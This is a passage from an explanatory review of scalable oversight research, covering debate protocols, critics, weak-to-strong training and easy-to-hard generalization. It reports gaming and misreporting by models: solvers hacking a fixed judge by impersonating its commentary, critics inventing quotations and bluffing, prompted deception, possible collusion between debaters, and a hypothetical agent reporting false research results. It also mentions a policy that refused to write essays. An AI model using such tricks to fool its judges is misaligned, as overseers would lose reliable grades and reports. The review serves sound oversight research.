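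The judges also had almost no influence on the outcome. The experts reached agreement in 607 cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the only judge for which the paper reports this, adopted their answer in 605. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that dishonest experts would be as much of a problem here as in debate. Dishonest experts may be a bigger problem here, because two models that share a wrong belief or a hidden goal could agree, and the judge would accept their answer. The method is useful for getting better answers from models that a developer already trusts, but it provides little oversight of untrusted models.

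### Conflicting results

Some differences between these studies have plausible explanations. Debate does better when the judge can't see the material, and it looks better when the consultant has to defend wrong answers. Other differences are harder to explain:

- Arnesen and colleagues found debate equal to or better than double consultancy, while Jiang and colleagues found it almost 8 points worse. On code, Elasky and colleagues could not close the gap to debate by adding a second consultant, but both of their consultants were defending their own solutions. Training, hidden texts and harder questions could all contribute.
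- Model judges did as well as people or better in the study by Rahman and colleagues. In the one by Carro and colleagues, people improved and most models didn't. The commercial models there had less to gain because they started out more accurate, but this doesn't explain why some got worse.
- Claude Opus 4.5 benefited greatly from a critic on puzzles, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after debates about technology. The models, tasks and protocols all differed, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

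### Deciding whether to use debate

Because of these conflicts, a developer can't assume that a published gain will carry over to a new task. A trial on the task itself would look like this:

1. Collect at least a few hundred answers whose correctness is known. For fuzzy tasks, insert known flaws into good work. With 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for an accuracy gain of 10.8 points ran from 5.0 to 17.5, so a sample that small would usually miss a gain of 2 or 3 points.
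2. Have the judge grade each answer with no arguments at all. Record how many wrong answers it accepts and how many right ones it rejects.
3. Have the critic grade the same answers. If it is no better than the judge, stop, since on the current evidence debate is unlikely to help.
4. Show the judge one critique per answer and measure the improvement over step 2. If the debaters will defend opposing answers, also compare with double consultancy.
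5. Replace some critiques with plausible but false ones. If the judge follows them, it is copying the critic, and the developer should use the method only with a critic that is trustworthy for other reasons.
6. Add rebuttals only if they improve the verdicts enough to justify their cost.
7. With human judges, vary which side comes first and collect votes independently. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, letting one debater answer the other within the same round gave the second speaker a significant advantage.

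If debate passes the trial, the developer should repeat it during training with new answers from the policy. The result only applies to answers like those in the sample, and a policy that learns from the judge's verdicts will start to produce different answers.

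## Training models by debate

A debate that helps a judge in a one-off trial can still fail as a source of rewards, because training changes the debaters. Suppose one wrong solution in 100 contains a phrase that makes the judge accept it. This would barely affect the results of a trial. But in training, solutions with that phrase earn high rewards, so the policy writes it more often, until most of its wrong solutions may contain it.

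The critic can also exploit the judge. If it finds an objection that makes the judge reject every solution, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and the model writing them learns nothing. Training works only if right solutions earn more on average than wrong ones. Win rates don't measure that difference, because two players who both get better at fooling the judge can each keep winning half their debates.

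### One round of training

The most thorough test so far is the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a stronger policy on competition-style mathematics. One round works as follows:

1. The policy, acting as the solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the question and the visible solution and writes a short critique.
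3. The judge reads the question, solution and critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training updates the policy in both roles, with about half of each batch for each. The judge never changes.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. They compared debate with two alternatives, training against the same judge without a critic and training on verifiable rewards. They treated the latter as an upper bound on performance.

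After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks make the solver more accurate.

To track how well the judge was doing, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

As in the F1 score, TP and FP count the right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and FN counts the right ones it rejects. TN counts the wrong ones it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 63 of them and 6 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. If it later accepts 24 of the wrong ones and still accepts 63 of the right ones, its MCC drops to 0.14, although 69% of its verdicts are still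 correct.

### Results with and without a critic

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. The solver had learned to add commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations became more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500, even though its weights never changed.

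With a critic, the judge's MCC went much longer without declining, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability is probably more useful than a higher peak, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with verifiable rewards. The performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from less rounded numbers, is

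PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on ground truth, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.45. This is not comparable with PGRs from studies in which a weak model labels data for a stronger one, because their baseline is usually the weak model's own accuracy. The judge here could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. With that as the baseline, debate would have a PGR of 0.76, but training without a critic would already have 0.56.

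The 45% is also imprecise because the gap is less than 5 points. At the lower end of debate's 95% interval (73.7%), the PGR would be only 23%. The ceiling comes from a single run, compared with three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers also used the correct answers to find each run's peak, which a developer could not do on a fuzzy task. A developer who trained for too long without a critic would get a model that scores well below 72.6%, so in practice debate might help more than the 45% suggests.

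The runs are harder to compare because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. It doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, but a run without a critic at the same learning rate would be a useful check.

### A weaker judge and misaligned prompts

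Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This weaker judge did worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With this rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique. The standard judge gained nothing from rebuttals, and neither did the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which involved no training. A rebuttal may therefore be worth the compute only when the judge is weak.

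The arguments were often dishonest. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. In its rebuttals, the solver used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Because one policy plays both roles, the model a developer deploys as a solver has also learned to bluff as a critic. The accuracy results don't show whether it bluffs only in debates.

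In another test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak during training, and the judge was again more reliable with a critic than without one. With the weakened judge, the solver's accuracy recovered even when the critic was also told to mislead the judge, although the judge made more mistakes. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than following the bad instruction.

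Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that when models were prompted to underperform on one topic, debate training restored their performance on that topic only slowly, and more slowly when the debates were longer. They call this a relatively mild test, and a model that had acquired a misaligned goal in training might be harder to correct.

### Limits on the critic

Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution. In the main runs, they therefore penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. They think players trained by debate will usually end up hacking the judge unless developers restrict them.

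Such limits can also exclude good criticism. In the blood-pressure example, a critic could say in 150 words that the code drops patients who left early, but probably could not show from forty trials that this changes the conclusion.

Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may have trouble convincing the judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using ground truth. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

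This qualifies Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions. That advantage may be necessary, but it isn't enough if the judge disregards the critic's arguments.

Two simpler remedies did worse than training without a critic. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

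### Skills and tricks that carry over

Kenton and colleagues also compared rewards on the training problems with rewards on held-out ones. The gap was much larger with verifiable rewards than with rewards from the judge, with or without a critic. With verifiable rewards, the gap grew considerably when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems.

A small gap usually suggests that a model has learned something general, but a model trained with a judge may have learned a general way to fool the judge. A trick that exploits the judge can work on almost any question, while a mathematical technique helps with only some of them. If this explanation is right, even a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the policy to fool it elsewhere. The researchers say they don't yet understand the cause. The gap is also in reward rather than accuracy, and accuracy on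 held-out problems was still highest with verifiable rewards.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar pattern but drew a more hopeful conclusion. They improved the debaters' prompts over 20 generations without changing the models' weights. In one condition they kept the prompts that won the most debates, and in the other those that best helped the judge find the right answer. The gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94% smaller for prompts selected for winning than for those selected for helping the judge, and the winning prompts did at least as well on the test questions.

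Reedi and colleagues take this as evidence that competition teaches reasoning that transfers to new questions. However, some of their runs used as few as three training questions. In a run with 100 questions, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations.

### Other experiments with optimized debaters

Arnesen and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that training debaters can help a judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained Llama 3 8B to debate about stories that the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

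Training models to debate raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), while training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first. Judges were just as accurate when each debater spoke only once and could not respond to the other, so rebuttals seem to have contributed little.

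This experiment was narrower than the one at Google DeepMind. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they could measure whether the judge chose better but not whether the model's own answers improved. The judge was a more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked at which parts of debate training do the work, without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew n solutions at random and submitted the one with the best score. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of submitting the one with rank k is

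(k / N)^n − ((k − 1) / N)^n

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. Raising n therefore simulates stronger training pressure, and the researchers could vary n separately for the solver and the critic.

On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, but with a critic added, selection made them more accurate. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. A rebuttal improved results on code and abstract puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

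Wells and others (2026) trained both players by reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. When the judge was the small Llama 3.1 8B, the critic's harsh language led the judge to reject more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then declared it wrong in the last turn.

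The solver's accuracy can rise even when the judge makes many mistakes, because training depends on differences in reward. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average. The solver stops learning only when that difference disappears.

The critic spoke last in these debates, but it also did in the main Google DeepMind runs, so this alone can't explain why the judge held up better there. Google DeepMind's tight word limits probably explain much of the difference, since its critics also hacked the judge without those limits. A more capable judge may have helped too. When Wells and others used a stronger judge, it also came to reject more of the correct solutions, but the change was slower and smaller.

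The studies also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that a frozen critic may be enough, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic. Both findings could be right, because selecting from 50 solutions only finds tricks the model already uses, while reinforcement learning can develop new ones that a frozen critic can't adapt to.

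All of these experiments used questions with known answers. For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring success with a more powerful judge not used in training. This is a reasonable start, but people should also read a sample of the outputs, because the policy that refused to write essays in Liu and colleagues' study earned high scores from a stronger judge too.

### A safety case based on debate

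Developers would need much more than higher accuracy on mathematics problems to show that a system trained by debate is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and others, 2025) sets out what else they would need. A safety case is a developer's argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

In this sketch, an AI agent does research for its developer in an offline data centre. It works for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument makes four claims:

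1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. With these strategies, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Training continues during use and keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

These claims rest on more specific premises, most of which have little or no support from the experiments on debate:

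| Claim | Premise | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debaters can play well with realistic amounts of compute | None; it needs a proof |
| 1 | Training finds the best strategies | Partial: in one mathematics experiment both players seemed to stop improving, but they may have settled on worse strategies |
| 1 | Debaters don't avoid winning strategies on purpose | Weak: models recovered from prompts to answer wrongly, sometimes slowly |
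| 2 | A short debate gives the same result as checking every possible argument | None; it needs a proof |
| 2 | Step-by-step arguments favour true answers | Some on reading and mathematics, none on open-ended research |
| 2 | Judges have no large systematic errors | Mixed: critics helped a model judge, but only under word limits |
| 2 | Small errors in probabilities don't change the answer | None |
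| 3 | Continued training keeps errors rare | None |
| 4 | Sabotage needs more bad actions than the agent can take | None; it depends on an analysis of possible attacks |

The experiments also tested a simpler kind of debate than the prover-estimator debate in the sketch. None of them trained a model to break its claims into parts while an opponent assigned probabilities to those parts. Prover-estimator debate has a weakness that a single critique of a whole solution may avoid. A debater can use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part won't notice. In the blood-pressure analysis, "left early" could mean one thing in the trials that support the drug and another in the rest.

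Human judges remain a concern even if model judges improve, because the model judges in the sketch are meant to imitate humans. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges' accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and others showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. A panel of different judges might reduce this risk, but only if its members don't share errors.

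Claim 4 depends on how the agent's errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The agent would take 10 bad actions per run on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a million. But an average of 1% could also mean that one run in 100 is bad from start to finish. In the sketch, developers reset the data centre after each run to prevent coordination between runs, but the sketch acknowledges that agents based on the same model might coordinate without communicating.

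Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not strong with 2025 techniques. They saw a major gap in that nothing guarantees debaters will explore their best strategies, and the later training experiments do not fill it. Kenton and colleagues add that debaters that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so debate training has to start with models that don't collude.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have tended to present them after development to justify the system. For debate, following the older practice would mean testing judges for systematic errors before training starts, when developers can still easily change the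 protocol.

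## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Critics, rubrics and debate are all meant to improve the grades a model learns from. Weak-to-strong training uses the flawed grades as they are and relies on the model becoming more accurate than them. If this worked reliably, people could train models on tasks they only partly understand. Most research on the method follows a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI.

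### The three-step experiment

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much compute in pretraining as the smallest. For each task, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on ground truth for half of the data. The teacher then labelled the other half.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
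3. They trained another copy of the larger model on ground truth, to see how well it could do with perfect labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the performance gap between the teacher and this ceiling that the student closes. The experiments used three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as common sense, sentiment and ethics. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

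| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% across the widest gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% across some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Students almost always beat their teachers, but this doesn't always mean that training helped. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR doesn't show this because it measures improvement over the teacher's performance, not over what the student could already do.

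Reward modelling had the worst results. It also matters most for alignment, because a policy that is better than its supervisors needs a reward model that is better than them too. With a PGR of 10%, the policy would learn from judgments barely better than the supervisors' own. Burns and colleagues concluded that training from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

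They didn't know why reward modelling did so much worse, but one experiment offers a clue. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, perhaps because it made the relevant concepts more prominent in the model. However, some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have given the student help that wouldn't be available for superhuman work.

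### Why a student can beat its teacher

A strong model doesn't have to learn the task from its weaker supervisor if pretraining has already taught it to represent whether an answer is correct. The supervisor's labels then only need to show it that this is what to report.

Burns and colleagues looked for a representation of the correct answers with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes trained on ground truth were 72% accurate on the original models and 78% after the models had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on ground truth gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

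The other part of the explanation is that the teacher's mistakes can be harder to learn than the truth. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, even though training rewarded them for copying. To test this explanation, the researchers made sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but improved little on them when the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, which let the student reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

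Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur turned this into a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They call the student's remaining disagreement with the teacher's labels the misfit. With errors measured as average squared differences, their result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Suppose two questions mean the same thing, so the student has to give both the same score. The true score is 0.6, but the teacher gives 0.9 to one and 0.5 to the other. The teacher's error is (0.3² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.05. The student's best fit to these labels is 0.7 for both questions, which leaves a misfit of (0.2² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.04. Its own error is 0.1² = 0.01, exactly the teacher's error minus the misfit. If the teacher had given both questions 0.7, the student could have matched its labels exactly, so the misfit would have been zero and the student's error would have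 equaled the teacher's.

The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and that any average of two functions it can learn is another function it can learn. Neural networks usually violate the second assumption. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and weakens this assumption by averaging several strong models. This version has an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

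Without these assumptions, disagreement is no longer a sign of improvement. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derived a bound that needs neither of them:

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √misfit)²

In the example, this allows an error of up to 0.18, more than three times the teacher's. A developer can measure the misfit without ground truth, but can't tell from it whether the student has corrected the teacher or made new mistakes.

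### What pretraining contributes

If students beat their teachers by using what they already represent, students taken from early in pretraining should not beat them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining. The teachers, models with about a billion parameters, labelled which responses were more helpful or harmless.

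The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 Pythia versions, failed to beat their teachers. Later versions improved and then levelled off. This fits the same paper's theory that weak labels can move a model closer to the right answer only if pretraining has already brought it close enough, and that the teacher's consistent errors limit how close it gets.

For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the accuracy of a linear probe on the pretrained model explained about 90% of the variation in the student's later performance. But Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so the student was itself a kind of linear probe. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the student needs a suitable representation in advance than it would be if they had trained the whole student.

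Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that can change their features. Their student is a two-layer network that starts with approximate information about where the relevant feature lies, but not the feature itself. They proved that the student can learn this feature from weak labels without destroying its features for other tasks. In the same setting, ordinary training on ground-truth labels can overwrite other features that resemble the target.

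The comparison is not quite fair to ordinary training, because the weak-to-strong student also gets inputs concentrated on the relevant task, which may account for some of its advantage. The proof explains how weak labels can efficiently draw out existing knowledge. It doesn't explain how the student surpasses the teacher, because it doesn't guarantee that the student finds the feature more accurately than the teacher did.

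### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to stop students from copying mistakes by rewarding them for trusting their own answers. They trained the student to minimize

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

where f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the student's own prediction turned into a definite yes (1) or no (0). CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

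This is the same as training on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's own yes-or-no prediction, where α is the weight on the student's prediction. Suppose the teacher gives yes a probability of 30%, while the student gives it 80%, which counts as a yes. Plain training pulls the student towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's prediction barely changes.

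This method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but it made results slightly worse when the student was small. Its rule for turning predictions into yes or no assumes that developers know what share of the answers should be yes, so it is hard to apply beyond simple classification.

The loss rewards confidence even when the student is wrong, so it can also entrench the student's mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports an example on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its GPT-2 teacher. The paper's method trains the student to predict whether it knows an answer. It uses the student's answer when the student confidently predicts that it does, and otherwise combines the teacher's label with labels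 for similar questions. The table gives PGR for a student with 14 billion parameters.

| Teacher | Task | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Science | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | Everyday situations | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Science | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Everyday situations | 21% | 21% | 45% |

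The selective method did best in all six cases, but it needs ground truth for questions from another dataset to teach the student to recognize what it knows. Using the method on tasks without ground truth would depend on this self-knowledge carrying over to them.

A better teacher helped more than any of these refinements. With plain training on BoolQ, replacing GPT-2 with Qwen-1.8B raised the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 80.9%, while the selective method with GPT-2 reached only 68.6%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. This is hard to see in PGR because a better teacher also raises the baseline. At least on these tasks, improving the labels, which is the aim of scalable oversight, helped more than making better use of bad ones.

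### Other refinements

One way to improve the labels is to use a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. In the OpenAI experiments, this helped considerably on chess, where plain training worked well only when the gap between supervisor and student was small. It helped a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. None of OpenAI's methods worked consistently across the three kinds of task. AI agents later searched for better methods and reached a PGR of 0.97 in one experiment.

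*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) applies a different refinement to open-ended answers. It compares the weak model before and after alignment training and generates text using the words that this training made more likely, to pass on what the weak model learned from the training with less of its general noise. The method improved scores on two chat benchmarks by about 16.5% on average over the original models. However, the gap between weak and strong models was narrow, with 3 billion parameters in the weak models and 7 or 8 billion in the strong ones. The method would also pass on any bias that the weak model picked up during alignment training, since it favours whatever that training made more likely.

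### Copying the teacher's mistakes

With enough data and training, a student that learns to predict its teacher perfectly will have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this. When the gap between student and teacher was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires ground-truth labels.

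Mistakes that follow a simple pattern are especially easy to copy. When the researchers mislabeled the longest questions, the student learned that pattern much faster than it learned a small model's natural mistakes. Length here is a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the labels but has nothing to do with the task. Shin and others (2025), cited by Osooli and colleagues, also warn of such shortcuts and of students amplifying their teachers' biases. In the blood-pressure example, a statistician who tends to trust analyses with clear charts could teach a student to make clear charts, even if most of her labels are right.

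The most worrying result comes from a test in which Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the teacher's label to every question. Average PGR dropped from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The set-up is artificial, but a model that can predict its human supervisor's labels could copy them without anyone adding them to the question.

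### Confident mistakes in blind spots

A student can also make mistakes that its teacher didn't teach it. Osooli and colleagues looked for cases where the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is unsure. They took pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one, and calculated how strongly each model favoured it on a scale from 0 to 1. A mistake counts as a blind-spot mistake if the student's score is below 0.25 and the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows blind-spot mistakes as a share of all the student's mistakes on two datasets of human preferences. Imitation here means training on preferred responses.

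| Teacher's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

For every type of teacher, students trained by reinforcement learning, which the original OpenAI experiments left out, had a larger share of these mistakes. The worst combination of teacher and student differed between the datasets, so the teacher's training also affects the risk.

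Osooli and colleagues call these mistakes deception, but their measure doesn't require the student to know that it is wrong. They also found that the mistakes were more common when the student's scores varied more (rank correlation 0.93), and they suggest that developers could use this variation as an early warning. The correlation may be partly built into the measure, because a student whose scores all stay close to 0.5 can't make a confident mistake, and the scores of several imitation-trained students varied little. The warning sign needs a larger test, since the study covered only eight combinations, all using Llama models.

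Developers could still use the idea without adopting the measure, by sending cases where the teacher is unsure and the student is confident to their best human reviewers. This would miss mistakes that both models make confidently, which are probably harder to find.

### Wider gaps

The effect of widening the gap between student and teacher varied across experiments. PGR rose with the student's size on language tasks but fell on chess. It also fell in the small image experiment with AlexNet as the teacher, from 58% to 42% when a stronger student replaced a weaker one. The stronger student was still more accurate (64.2% against 60.7%), but it fell further short of the accuracy it could reach when trained on correct labels.

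Burns and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the moderately superhuman models in their plan might involve a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective compute, which is well within the range of their experiments. But the language tasks and chess puzzles showed opposite trends within that range. Predicting which trend alignment research would follow requires knowing whether it is more like the language tasks or the chess puzzles.

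### Training without a teacher

If the teacher's labels only point to something the student already represents, it may be possible to do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and others, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization, in which a model trains on labels that it makes itself. The version for large datasets works as follows:

1. The model labels every question, then changes labels that contradict each other. For example, it can't accept two different answers to the same sum.
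2. The algorithm splits the questions into groups and keeps logically related questions together.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels from all the other groups. The copy then relabels the group it hasn't seen.
4. The algorithm removes any new contradictions, combines the labels and trains the model on them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several times.

The algorithm favours labels that the model can predict from one another. Correct labels should have this property because they follow a common rule, while scattered mistakes do not. If the model assigns each of ten labels a probability of 90% based on the labels before it, the whole set has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 60% per label, the set's probability falls to about 0.6%, so the algorithm would favour the first set.

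*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method has matched training on ground-truth labels, as have several others that use only a pretrained model and unlabelled questions. Most weak-to-strong students do worse than that, so weak labels may sometimes do more harm than good.

The same paper offers a theoretical explanation. A model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, most of which fail on new questions. Preferring coherent answers narrows these to the ones that are likely under a pretrained model. The paper proves that a pretrained model gives the best worst-case guarantee of any available starting point. It also notes that the full process is not really unsupervised, because the pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of human text.

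Coherent labels can still be wrong, however. If a model has a consistent misconception, each copy can learn it from the labels in the other groups. A model could also label the drug analyses by whether a typical reviewer would approve of them, and those labels might be just as coherent as labels based on whether the analyses are right. The algorithm has no way to determine which set its developers want. Even inaccurate human labels are useful here, because they can rule out some of the unwanted interpretations.

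### From capabilities to values

These experiments show that a model can do a task better than the supervisor whose labels it was trained on. Alignment also requires the model to adopt the supervisor's intentions, and the results on capabilities are weak evidence that it would.

In most of the experiments, the student and the supervisor are both meant to give correct answers. When they disagree, the student is often right because it has more knowledge. The confidence loss uses this by strengthening the student's own predictions. But suppose a hospital wants every sign of kidney damage in the first paragraph of a report, however small the risk, and the student tends to leave minor risks out of summaries. If the student confidently overrides the labels here, it follows its own tendency instead of the hospital's intention. A measure of disagreement such as misfit can't distinguish this from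 correcting a mistake in the labels.

Burns and colleagues recognized part of this problem. One assumption behind their plan is that the concepts developers care about, such as honesty, are natural to the model and mean what people would want them to mean. This seems reasonable for matters of fact, such as whether code contains a backdoor. It is less safe for following instructions, which depends on what a particular user wants.

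Some of the language tasks tested moral judgment, but a model can judge correctly without acting on its judgments. For example, it can correctly label a statement as dishonest and still make similar statements when this earns a reward. The usual way to address this is to turn the student into a reward model and train a policy against it, but weak-to-strong training performed worst on reward modelling.

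Weak-to-strong training is therefore probably best used today to build classifiers for factual questions about safety, where developers can check a sample of the answers. To find out whether it can also pass on intentions, researchers could train a weak teacher on an unusual rule like the hospital's and let it make some mistakes. If the student applies the rule in the cases the teacher got wrong, it has learned the intention rather than gone back to its own habit of leaving out minor risks.

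## Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

In weak-to-strong training, a model learns from labels that are often wrong. Easy-to-hard training uses only correct labels, but they cover only the tasks that people can supervise. In the blood-pressure example, the developers would train the model on small analyses that the statistician can check completely, then hope it does as well on an analysis of hundreds of trials.

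A typical experiment uses questions with known answers:

1. Rank the questions by hardness.
2. Train one copy of the model on easy questions and another on the same number of hard ones.
3. Test both copies, and the untrained model, on hard questions that neither copy has seen.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gain from training on hard questions that training on easy ones also provides. The ceiling is the copy trained on hard questions, and the baseline is the strong model before training, so the method gets no credit for what that model could already do. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) instead subtracts accuracy at higher difficulties from accuracy at the trained ones. That difference can be large even if training on hard questions would have been no better, so a large difference alone doesn't show that transfer failed.

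### Hard for whom

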